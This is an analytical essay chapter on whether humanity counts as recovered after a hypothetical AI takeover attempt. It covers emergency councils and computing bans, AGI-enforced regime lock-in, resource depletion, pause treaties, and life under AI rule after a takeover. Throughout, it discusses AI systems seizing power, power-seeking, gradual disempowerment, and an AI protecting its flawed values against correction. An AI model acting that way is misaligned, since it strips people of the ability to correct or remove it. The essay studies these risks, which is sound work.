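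They could also make the council's powers expire. In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation may bind the next, and that every law should lapse after 19 years. Under that rule, the council would have had to win renewal in years 19 and 38. In a modern example, the international satellite project Intelsat began under interim agreements. Talks on a permanent arrangement started five years later, and the new arrangement took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

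MacAskill suggests that an expiry date could depend on the calendar or on how much computation people have done since the law took effect. Under the second option, a council that banned large-scale computing would delay its own expiry almost indefinitely. A calendar date would help only if someone else decided on renewal, because the council would control most of the information about the threat. A better rule would end its powers automatically unless an independent body found evidence for keeping them.

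There is a serious argument for leaving power with a few people, at least if they are the right people. Forethought's essay describes a model in which a good future depends on getting several separate things right, and getting any one wrong ruins the outcome. Suppose there are ten such things. If a different group decides each one, with a 50% chance of choosing well, all ten go well about once in 1,000 times. A single ruler who gets either everything right or everything wrong, with only a 40% chance of getting everything right, would be about 400 times more likely to get all ten right.

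The arithmetic is correct, but any real ruler would be right about some things and wrong about others. MacAskill himself warns that people who seek power may be wrong about how nobly they would use it, and that others may be wrong about whom to trust. He expects dictators to be more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He adds that a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments, which makes moral mistakes harder to correct. These objections apply to the council even if its first members were admirable, because over 40 years most of them would have handed their seats to successors who wanted the job.

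### Gruetzemacher's test

The world in year 40 fails Gruetzemacher's test, under which a recovery is inadequate if it "precludes future options or concentrates power," no matter how much people produce.

Gruetzemacher bases the test on work at RAND, an American research institute. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency while living alongside AI systems and countries have security arrangements that keep their rivalry stable enough to allow this. Gruetzemacher draws on their ideas that people should learn from each incident how to handle the next and should preserve "strategic optionality", the freedom to change course later. The conclusion about what makes a recovery adequate is his own inference.

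Options, like control, always belong to someone. Yuan's (2026) Chinese summary of the RAND report, also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, quotes the report's claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". That claim is about the freedom of states, and a country could keep every option open in its dealings with other countries while its own citizens had no say in which one it chose. Gruetzemacher covers this case by explicitly mentioning concentrated power.

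A recovery can pass one half of the test and fail the other. The council might keep its options open, since it could reverse a policy overnight without consulting anyone, but it would still fail because it concentrates power. Conversely, if voters everywhere in a democratic world freely chose to abolish advanced computing and destroyed the knowledge needed to rebuild it, power would remain dispersed, but later generations would have lost a major option.

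The test can't be applied without a time limit. Every emergency concentrates power for a while, and a government that refused to act until everyone had voted might lose to the AI. Every recovery also closes off some options, because a society that rebuilds its power grid one way can't easily switch to another. The test is most useful if people use it to check whether power has returned to a wider public once the immediate danger has passed, and whether the options lost were important. A council that had restored elections in year 5 and kept only a small inspection force could pass. A council still ruling in year 40 would need a very strong reason, and the possibility of a surviving AI isn't strong enough, since it could justify ruling forever.

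### The second attempt at advanced AI

A decline in values or freedom that would once have lasted decades could become permanent if someone built advanced AI before the decline ended. Survivors who kept their libraries and engineers would know that advanced AI was possible and roughly how to build it. Whoever built it would have to decide whose instructions it followed. Several companies and governments might have shared that decision before the attack, but under the ban the council could make it alone.

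Forethought's essay on path-dependence, drawing on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, explains how a dominant government could then make its laws last. It would train an artificial general intelligence, which could do nearly any intellectual work a human can, to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It would give the system enough power to do this, for example by making all police and military robots obey the constitution. It would store copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. Humans might not really be in charge under such a system.

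Several forces that normally bring down regimes would also weaken. Rulers die, but new technology might let them live indefinitely or leave behind an AI that closely imitated them. Young people grow up with different ideas from their parents, but a government might be able to choose the next generation's preferences. AI surveillance could expose rebellions early, and better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes. A single world government would have no foreign rivals to overthrow it or show its citizens a better way to live.

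The council would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In year 40, a council that had followed this pattern would be ten years into its 40-year third term. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each term, it would have roughly an even chance of lasting 1,270 years, because the terms keep doubling. If the risk also halved from one term to the next, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that a regime can become permanent without passing an obvious point of no return.

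Later generations have often reformed what they inherited, so the usual reply is that they could do so again. Empires have fallen, and people have abandoned ideas that once seemed unshakeable. MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Reform has depended on rulers dying, young people disagreeing with them, and outsiders competing with them. If AI removed those causes, past reforms would be a poor guide to future ones. Some values have also disappeared without anyone reviving them. A crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350.

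The reply is much stronger for the years before the second AI exists. Suppose the survivors have a 1% chance each year of replacing a bad regime. If advanced AI returns after 30 years, the regime has a 74% chance of still being in power to shape it. If AI takes 200 years to return, the chance is 13%. The computing ban therefore does some good by giving people time to reform the government before anyone can make it permanent. This benefit disappears if the council exempts itself, and it shrinks if the ban also stops citizens from organizing.

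A bad regime might not last, even after AGI arrives. Forethought's essay says a dictator might later give up power or reconsider, though MacAskill considers this less likely when nobody can argue back. Using AGI to lock in a regime also works only if the builders can reliably give an AI the goals they want, and the catastrophe began because people failed to do this. If the council tried to lock in its rule before solving that problem, it could cause a second AI catastrophe instead.

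## Does it count if humanity is left in a worse technological position?

In year 40 of the hypothetical case, the survivors still have no large-scale computing. They could build it, but the council forbids it. Survivors of a worse disaster might lack the fuel, metal or skills to build it at all. Others might rebuild everything, including the kind of AI that attacked them, without having learned how to control it.

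### Using up the easy resources

Miners take the richest ores and the shallowest coal first. What remains is harder to reach, and people reach it with machines that a collapsed society would no longer have. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, compares this to a civilization that lives on the fruit of one tall apple tree. People pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders as they go. If they fall back to short ladders, they will already have picked all the apples they can reach.

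Fuel is gone once burnt. Metals and phosphorus remain after use but end up scattered over land and sea, and gathering them takes energy. Arepo estimates that much of the metal people have ever refined would corrode into thinly spread particles within perhaps 500 years. Recycling loses material too. If people recycle a metal once a decade and lose 5% each time, about half is gone after 130 years.

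Most writers on collapse treat this as an obstacle to regaining industry. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's resources, and at less than 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Arepo thinks the greater loss comes afterwards. He defines recovery as regaining technology up to the point where a civilization could destroy itself again. From there, people would still have to survive until they could settle other stars, and scarce resources would make that take longer. His formula for a rebuilt civilization's chance of getting through is:

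chance of success = (1 − r)^(N × f)

r is the annual risk of a catastrophe that wrecks civilization, and N is the number of years the dangerous period would last with the resources we started with. The "friction", f, is how many times longer that period lasts with the resources that remain. The table uses Arepo's most optimistic case, in which N is 120 years and humanity has already survived 80 of them. The row for a friction of 1 applies his formula to a world where depletion makes no difference.

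| Civilization | Chance of success at 0.1% annual risk | At 1.6% annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, with 40 years to go | 96% | 52% |
| Rebuilt, friction of 1 | 89% | 14% |
| Rebuilt, friction of 1.4 | 84% | 6% |
| Rebuilt, friction of 4 | 62% | About 0 |
| Rebuilt, friction of 16 | 15% | About 0 |

At the low risk, depletion can matter a great deal. With a friction of 16, a collapse is about 85% as bad as extinction, even if survivors are certain to regain industry. At the high risk, most of the damage comes from having to live through the first 80 years again, though depletion adds to it.

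The inputs are guesses. Arepo got the 120 years by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to develop a Mars colony, and he doubts that anyone can estimate friction even to within a factor of ten. Michael Dickens, commenting on the essay, also found a flaw in the apple tree parable. Once people have rebuilt the tall ladders, they can reach the high branches as easily as before, so the parable explains why recovery is hard but not why progress afterwards would be slow. Arepo conceded this. For his formula to hold, some disadvantage must persist after industry returns, and the best candidate is energy. If a society has to use more of its energy to get energy, it has less left for everything else, including research.

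### What survivors would inherit

Arepo reports that Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that later civilizations might have it as easy as we did, or easier, because we have left so much useful material on the surface. A steel girder is a far richer source of iron than any ore, and melting down scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make the metal from ore.

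He accepts that scrap metal is a windfall but thinks it is a small one. Survivors can collect it only once, and it shrinks as it rusts. A mine yields all its ore in one place, with a railway or road to carry it, while scrap collectors might have to search hundreds of miles. These objections are strong if a thousand years pass between civilizations, or if there have already been two collapses. They are weak after 40 years, when nearly all the metal is still usable and, in the hypothetical case, most factories are still standing.

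Surviving knowledge also helps, but only up to the old technological frontier. Arepo allows that the main slowdown might come at that point, when survivors have to invent new technology with more expensive energy.

Wind, sunlight and rivers will still be available after any number of collapses, and uranium may last for some time. In Arepo's mildest case, a friction of 1.4, a rebuilt society might run mainly on nuclear power or get better returns from renewables by designing its economy around them from the start. In his severe case, a friction of 16, it might have to get most of its energy from solar power no more efficient than today's. Solar panels are also a poor first step, because making them requires very pure silicon and a working industry. A simple water turbine would be a better first step, but only for people who live near a suitable river.

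Dickens agrees with Arepo that depletion probably outweighs the windfall, but he isn't confident and doubts that anyone understands the question well. Depletion is a good reason to worry about survivors who lose industry for centuries, but it does little to show that the world in year 40 has been permanently weakened.

### A ban as stagnation or as survival

Bostrom's classification of existential risks includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. By maturity he means close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that any civilization could achieve. A permanent ban on advanced AI might therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone under it were healthy and free. That depends on whether people could eventually reach maturity without such AI, which nobody knows.

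Supporters of an international halt think humanity will not survive without one. In its *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects uncontrolled AI to cause human extinction, calls a global halt the only sufficient response. It suggests that an AI disaster might persuade governments to begin with a short pause, to give themselves time to prepare a long one. On this view, a ban like the council's would be part of the recovery.

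In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose a much narrower halt than the council's ban. They want to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI applications. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI and open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present course.

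They also intend the halt to be temporary, lasting until developers could build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. Anyone who accepts their view of the danger can therefore still share Bostrom's hope of reaching technological maturity. The dispute is about whether such a ban would ever be lifted.

### Whether the ban can end

A ban that people can lift destroys no potential in the strict sense, but its effect on expected value depends on how likely they are to lift it. Suppose a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100, a permanent ban is worth 5 and extinction is worth 0. Without a ban, humanity has a 30% chance of the good future and otherwise goes extinct. A ban gives researchers time to raise that chance to 80% if it is eventually lifted. The ban then improves humanity's prospects if the chance of lifting it is more than one in three. If the chance of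 the good future without a ban were 70%, the chance of lifting the ban would have to be more than about 87%.

The terms of the ban affect these odds. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets no end date. Members would review the treaty every three years, and a majority of its executive council could adjust technical limits, but changing its basic purpose would require an amendment that no member state rejected. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states could still use force if it then worked towards superintelligence. According to the commentary, the rules are rigid so that governments cannot weaken them under short-term pressure. That rigidity could also let one government keep the ban in place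 long after the danger had passed.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause could become a "de facto permaban" without anyone deciding to make it permanent. He compares decision-makers to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always thinks "not today". The same could happen even if everyone reasoned consistently. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they have time to wait a few decades. By then, a new group of healthy people is in charge, and they have time to wait too. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but he is more worried about delay under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion, like the council in year 40.

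A ban could also slow the research needed to lift it safely. Bostrom expects safety work to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. On his account, a ban that stops people from ever building such a system leaves them with slower progress. Scher and colleagues make the strong counterargument that the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers could learn most during the period they are least likely to survive. Survivors of the hypothetical attack might have one advantage over today's researchers, the records of an AI that actually tried to take over.

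Short delays are best in most cases under Bostrom's models, but the models include only the interests of people already alive. He assumes these people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it could cure ageing. Launching superintelligence would then raise their life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his basic timing formula would be after about nine years, with the risk still at 19%. He notes that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 2.5 billion would die during a 40-year ban, three times as many as in the attack, although nobody knows how many superintelligence would have saved.

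These results show what people alive today could lose from a long ban, but not that it would damage humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be best for the long term if they reduce existential risk. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to analyse timing from this long-term perspective too, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

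A ban is a postponement if it states what evidence would end it, if people outside the enforcing body can judge that evidence, and if research continues in the meantime. The council's ban meets none of these conditions, so an observer should count much of what it withholds as probably lost.

### A contented civilization that never leaves Earth

Suppose the ban never ends and nobody minds. People live peaceful, comfortable lives on Earth for about 600 million years, until the planet becomes uninhabitable. If they never reach technological maturity, this counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's classification.

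Arepo objects that nobody alive at the time would recognize it as a catastrophe. If everyone came to believe that adding happy people does not make the world better, they might see no reason to settle other stars, and under the definition their agreement would count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo rejects that moral view, but he doesn't think a definition should rule it out. He would ask separately how long humanity lasts and how well people live.

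The usual defence is that the category measures what humanity has lost, not how people feel. Arepo supports this in a later essay that compares early extinction, survival until Earth becomes uninhabitable, and a civilization that spreads among the stars for much of the universe's habitable lifetime. Arepo thinks the third outcome improves on the second by far more than the second improves on the first, because so many more people would live. On that view, people on Earth could be content even though humanity had lost nearly all the value it could have achieved.

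This defence works only for people who think that additional good lives make the world better, and only if those lives are good. Dickens points out that settling the stars could be much worse than staying on Earth if it spread the suffering of wild animals. People who care only about those already alive have a different reason to regret the ban, because each generation might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. They would be content partly because they did not know what they had missed.

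It also matters why people stay. A society that cannot leave because it has burnt its fuel has lost an option that earlier generations had, while one that could leave but freely decides in each generation to stay still has that option. Someone who values additional lives should say that the second society's prospects have fallen too, because an option that people will never use adds nothing to expected value. But "catastrophe" is a misleading word for a choice that everyone affected has made freely and can still reverse, and for most purposes such a society has recovered.

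### When the danger returns with the technology

A society that lifts its ban, or never had one, may end up in the same position as the old world just before the attack. Arepo asks whether the result of building advanced AI is largely predetermined, so that if it went well once, it would probably go well again after a collapse. By the same reasoning, if one AI tried to take over, survivors should expect another trained in the same way to try too, unless they have found out what went wrong.

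They could also get back to that point much faster than their predecessors did. The old world had to invent its training methods, build the chips and then spend months training a model. That training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone can copy. A survivor who finds the weights of a dangerous model and enough working chips can run it without repeating the training. A survivor who has the chips and the published methods but no weights would have to train a new model. Someone with only the methods would first have to rebuild a chip industry, which could take decades. The methods are likely to last longest because they fit in printed books, so libraries that help people rebuild would also preserve instructions for making another dangerous model.

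A ban on training could not remove every copy of a model whose weights had already been published. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took between 4 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues. Both exceed the proposed limit, and both companies published the weights for anyone to download. Neither model is known to be capable of a takeover, but a ban would also fail to remove every copy of a more dangerous model if its developers had published it before the catastrophe.

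Old equipment can also become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues note that the capability of models trained with a fixed amount of computation rises quickly as methods improve, which is why they would restrict research as well as chips. The If Anyone Builds It treaty would let people own the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, powerful AI chips made by Nvidia, without monitoring. At full speed, those chips would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. But if better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every four years, by year 40 the same chips could achieve in about 17 hours what had originally taken two years. A ban on research would slow this, but according to the treaty's commentary, some progress may be impossible to stop, and new ways of prompting an old model could make it perform much better without any training.

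A ban can be more dangerous to lift the longer it lasts. Bostrom describes a pause on AI development during which chips and algorithms keep improving. When it ends, developers can use all the improvements at once, and AI advances explosively in a world with no experience of the weaker systems that would otherwise have come first. In an extreme case, people could eventually run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, and no authority could enforce a ban. A writer in the online magazine Persuasion thinks that even without a catastrophe, the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years.

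A catastrophe might reverse this trend for a while. If it destroyed most chips and the plants that make them, the survivors would have few machines to track and few factories to inspect. They could also build controls into each new chip from the start. The treaty's commentary suggests hardware locks that stop a chip from working unless several governments keep approving it. Today's governments would have to introduce such locks in an industry that has already sold millions of chips. In the hypothetical case, however, most factories are intact and the old chips are still installed, so the survivors would face much the same problem that governments failed to solve before the catastrophe.

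## Could humanity count as recovered while AI systems stay in charge?

In the hypothetical case, governments stop the AI before it can take over. Suppose instead that the shutdown fails and the AI ends the fighting after 800 million deaths. In year 40, people on Earth hold elections, run their own courts and live longer than their grandparents did. The AI rarely interferes, but nobody could stop it if it did. These people have rebuilt without regaining control. Whether they have recovered depends on whether control matters in itself or only as protection against a bad outcome.

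### A takeover without violence

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill describes a gentler case in which an AI that cares somewhat about humanity takes over without violence. It would let people keep "a flourishing sovereign society on Earth" while it controlled resources outside the solar system. It might use those resources to torture simulated copies of its enemies, make something worthless like paperclips, or build an AI civilization that flourishes on its own terms.

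Almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie beyond the solar system, so people would keep only a tiny share. Someone who adds up the value of every life would judge this takeover mainly by what the AI did with the rest of space, but a person who cares mostly about people now alive and their descendants on Earth might see little loss.

MacAskill cautions in a footnote that if developers have failed so badly that an AI takes over, they have probably also failed to give it any desirable goals. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 20% of the most powerful AI systems cared about people, and those systems were a quarter as likely as the others to seize power, only about 6% of takeovers would be by an AI that cared about people. An AI that had already killed 800 million people would be even less likely to care about them.

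The caveat is weaker if developers can fail to make an AI that lets people correct it but still partly succeed in making it want to do good. MacAskill calls the first property corrigibility and the second value-alignment. An AI that was partly value-aligned but not corrigible might take over because it wanted to do good, but its mistakes could still last. MacAskill expects an AI with slightly wrong moral views to protect those views, whereas one with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might eventually correct itself. He doubts that companies will build an AI that revises its own morality, because they want models to make predictable moral judgements.

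### Disempowerment as an existential catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, roughly in Ord's sense. If he is right, the people in year 40 have not recovered, however well they live.

Carlsmith accepts that disempowerment would be much less bad if the AI went on to create a good future, but he sees no strong reason to expect one. He is not persuaded by the hope that all sufficiently intelligent minds would discover the same moral truths and act on them. He argues that if programmers built an AI to lose at chess, making it smarter would not make it start trying to win. He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent agents would cooperate because cooperation benefits them. But he thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AI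 is much more powerful than people, and he notes that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities.

Carlsmith's claim covers only disempowerment that people did not intend. He writes that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it "on purpose, with full knowledge" of what they are doing. AI systems might also have legitimate claims to political rights, and he does not think humans have a deep right to power over them. He wants people to keep control until they understand the options well enough to choose wisely.

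Carlsmith also considers a compromise much like the one in year 40. If an AI had made so many copies of itself that people could remove them all only by an extreme step such as destroying every computer, people might share power with it or confine it to one domain. He doubts that this would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and plenty of chances to get it.

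"Disempowerment" can refer to several losses, some much worse than others. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems have illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build good lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization. People in MacAskill's case can still build good lives, but they have lost nearly all influence over what happens beyond Earth.

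*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Bales's argument that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. The paper also points out that a leading theorem about power-seeking defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an AI could seek power selflessly, to benefit humanity. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore needs evidence about what an AI would do with power, not only evidence that it would seek power.

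### Would people continue to live well?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people's lives could get worse once they lose influence, even if no AI ever plans a takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. AI could remove that need. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that had replaced their workers with AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become richer. Eventually people might be unable to get even the resources they need to survive.

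This argument is strongest for a world of competing companies and states, where those that spend resources on people lose to those that don't. It is weaker for a single AI ruler that has no rivals and values people for their own sake, because such a ruler would provide for people even if it didn't need their labour, as parents do for their children. But those people would have nothing to bargain with, so their welfare would depend entirely on the ruler's goals staying the same.

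### Successors as part of humanity

Humanity might not lose its potential even if an AI civilization took its place. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Ord writes that if people give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", his definition of existential catastrophe should count them as part of humanity. Bales quotes a definition from Bostrom that also extends beyond humans to intelligent life originating on Earth. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could achieve a nearly ideal future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it.

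MacAskill points out in Forethought's essay on path-dependence that an AI that disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization. People who think takeover is bad in the long run therefore have to believe that this civilization would be worse than a human one. MacAskill suspects that most readers do believe this.

Even if humanity is defined broadly, not every AI would count as its successor. A machine that turned planets into paperclips, for example, would probably not be a moral agent. Having worthy successors also would not settle whether the human survivors had recovered. If a family died in a fire and good neighbours moved into the rebuilt house, the street might recover even though the family had not. Anyone who claims that humanity has recovered under AI rule should therefore say whether "humanity" includes the AI.

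### Could people take power back?

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people ruled by a superintelligent AI would be unfree even if it treated them kindly. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. By this standard, people under a benevolent dictator are unfree even if the dictator never gives an unwelcome order. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but they could not overthrow a superintelligent AI. Sparrow compares people under such an AI to the pets of a kind owner, and thinks they might work to please it for fear that it would turn against them.

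Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would commit us to hoping God does not exist. Nobody could overthrow a perfectly good and all-powerful God, yet many people would like one to exist. Luck also notes that Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" or something similar could sustain the kind of state he recommends.

Luck's comparison suggests that giving up freedom in Pettit's sense might be worthwhile if the ruler were certain to be good. But the God in his argument is good by definition, while people would have to judge from limited evidence whether an AI was good. Being able to remove the AI is valuable insurance in case they are wrong.

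The value of this insurance depends on how likely the AI is to be good. Suppose a future under a good AI ruler is worth 100, a future under a bad one is worth nothing, and a future under human rule is worth 60. If the AI has an 80% chance of being good, its permanent rule has an expected value of 80, more than human rule. A 75% chance of removing a bad AI and returning to human rule would raise this to 89. But if the AI has only a 6% chance of being good, as in the earlier example, its permanent rule is worth 6, a tenth of the value of human rule. A 75% chance of removing a bad AI would raise this to about 48.

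People do not strictly need to regain control for their prospects to recover. After a hostile takeover, however, their prospects are unlikely to be good without it, and an AI that seized power by force is also the kind least likely to let people remove it.

### Did people agree to it?

Survivors might sign a peace treaty with the AI in year 1, but agreeing to the demands of a machine that has just killed 800 million people is not meaningful consent. The treaty would fail Carlsmith's standard of a deliberate and informed choice. So would the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which companies and governments might each willingly hand over a little power without anyone choosing the overall result.

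Some people object much less to AI systems gaining power gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade than to AI systems seizing it suddenly by force or by breaking the law. But lawful trade could still leave people helpless. For example, AI systems might buy farmland and use it for something else until many people could no longer afford food. The people who went hungry would not have agreed to these sales, even though every seller did.

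Consent to AI rule proves little if AI systems have changed what people believe and want, a possibility that Bales raises. The same is true of consent to a dictator who designs citizens to approve of him. Even a free, well-informed electorate might make the mistake of choosing a permanent AI ruler.

MacAskill leaves open whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process. If it does, a world that an AI took by force would fall short of a great future even if everyone in it flourished. Otherwise, consent matters mainly because people who have a choice are less likely to accept a ruler that would harm them.

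### Three kinds of AI rule

Welfare, reversibility and consent can give different verdicts on the same arrangement.

| Arrangement | Do people live well? | Could they take power back? | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent AI ruler after a takeover | Yes | No | No |
| AI that takes over but later returns power | Yes | Only after a full return | No |
| Delegation that people can revoke | Yes, if it works | Yes | Yes |

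People under the benevolent ruler have rebuilt, and forty years of kind treatment would be some evidence that their prospects are good. An AI that people cannot remove has little reason to pretend, so its good behaviour is better evidence than that of an AI that still needs their trust. But it might treat them well only because doing so takes few resources, and stop when it finds another use for the land. An observer could reasonably say that these people live well, but should hesitate to say that humanity has recovered.

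Carlsmith's claim is about permanent disempowerment, so it doesn't cover an AI that later returns power. Suppose an AI announces in year 10 that it will leave in year 40, and people have good reason to believe it. Their prospects improve in year 10, but they regain control only in year 40, and only if the AI can no longer take power back whenever it likes. Otherwise they are like the horse in an example Luck takes from Pettit, which goes where it pleases only because its rider lets it. A full return of power could complete the recovery without making the original takeover legitimate, since people can recover from a wrong they never agreed to.

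Humanity can pass all three tests while delegating work to AI systems. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent and the coach acts for their benefit. People could similarly let AI systems run power grids, hospitals and even ministries. If people could still direct, correct and shut down those systems, they would have regained control without doing the work themselves.

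People must be able to use the right to revoke without serious harm to themselves. If switching off the AI would cause a famine, they would have little real control despite their legal right. Competition could have a similar effect if any country that took power back from its AI systems would fall behind other countries.

In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill suggests that decisions about AI rights should also have expiry dates, but an expiry date might not keep political rights reversible. Digital minds could multiply much faster than people, so if each had a vote, they would soon hold almost all the voting power. If people gave them the vote for a 20-year trial, digital minds would have enough votes by the end of it to decide whether they kept that right.

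## Has a scarred but surviving civilization recovered?

Suppose the hypothetical case goes well after year 40. The council hands power to elected governments, inspectors conclude that no copy of the AI survives, and the computing ban ends. The economy grows by 4% a year, so by year 80 output has almost caught up with its old trend. The population is larger than before the attack, and humanity's long-term prospects are as good as they were then. This world meets all three criteria for recovery. It is also a scarred civilization, meaning one that survives and functions but carries lasting losses, including the deaths of 800 million people.

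### What stays lost

Births can restore the old population, but they do nothing for the people who died. A small ethnic group can also disappear in a disaster without much effect on the global figures. Suppose all 500 speakers of a language live in one Arctic town that loses its heating during the shutdown. Their deaths could end the language, even though they made up only one in 16 million people worldwide.

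Many peoples have disappeared while the world's population kept growing. *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, quotes the activist Winona LaDuke's figure of more than 2,000 Indigenous nations lost in the western hemisphere. The exact number depends on what counts as a separate nation.

Other losses are harder to count. Neighbours who informed on each other under the council may never trust each other again. A boatbuilder who died without an apprentice may have had skills that no book records. People short of fuel may have cut down an old forest, which could take centuries to grow back.

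A forest can also be lost to the people who lived with it even if all its species survive elsewhere. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte writes in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* that he and Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, often discuss this kind of loss. For many Indigenous peoples, they say, losing local access to an important plant or animal through colonial rule is comparable to its extinction. In *Our Ancestors’ Dystopia Now*, Whyte (2016) adds that Indigenous restoration work tends to focus on particular species with long ties to local people. A new plantation might store as much carbon as the old forest without restoring any of those ties.

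A loss can lower the value of the future, be impossible for any later gain to replace, or both. If a transformer burns out, output falls until someone builds another, and then nothing is missing. Nobody can replace a grandmother who dies, though her death may make no difference to the next million years. Some losses are permanent but replaceable. Burnt coal will never return, but other energy sources can replace it.

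| Loss | Can it come back? | Can something else replace it? | Could the long-term future be worse without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dead | No | No | Not necessarily |
| A language with no speakers left | Partly, if recordings survive | No | Slightly |
| Trust between strangers | Yes, perhaps over generations | Partly, through reliable courts | Yes, if people cooperate less |
| A skill nobody wrote down | Sometimes, by rediscovery | Often, by another method | Yes, if people need it and cannot replace it |
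| An old forest | Over centuries, if its species survive | For timber, but not for the people who lived with it | Yes, if other species depend on it |

Lower trust could do far more long-term damage than the loss of one language, especially if it lasted, but people have a better chance of rebuilding trust than of recovering a lost language. Which loss seems worst depends on whether an observer considers only the future, where lower trust matters most, or what is gone for good, starting with the dead.

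### The case for calling it recovered

The best-known argument for giving survival so much weight comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone

Derek Parfit writes that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and extinction. He believes the second difference is "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization's possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed.

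If we count only the people alive when the war begins, the majority view is right, because the step from peace to the 99% war accounts for 99 of every 100 deaths. Parfit reaches his conclusion by also counting everything that could come later. He expects classical utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would prevent future happiness. He expects the same of people who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, because extinction would prevent further achievements in these areas.

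His comparison depends on the survivors' chances of rebuilding. Suppose the future is worth 100 after peace and nothing after extinction. If the survivors of the 99% war have a 90% chance of achieving that future, the war reduces its expected value by 10, and extinction would reduce it by another 90. If their chance is 50%, the two losses are equal. Below 50%, the war is the larger loss, so the majority view is right even about the distant future. Baum and colleagues gave roughly even odds of regaining lost industry. If a good future needs industry, those odds would make the two losses about equal.

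In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) similarly ranks disasters that humanity can recover from below existential ones. He classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is "endurable" if people can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it annihilates them or irreversibly cripples their potential. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He writes that even the worst past disasters are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humanity as a whole.

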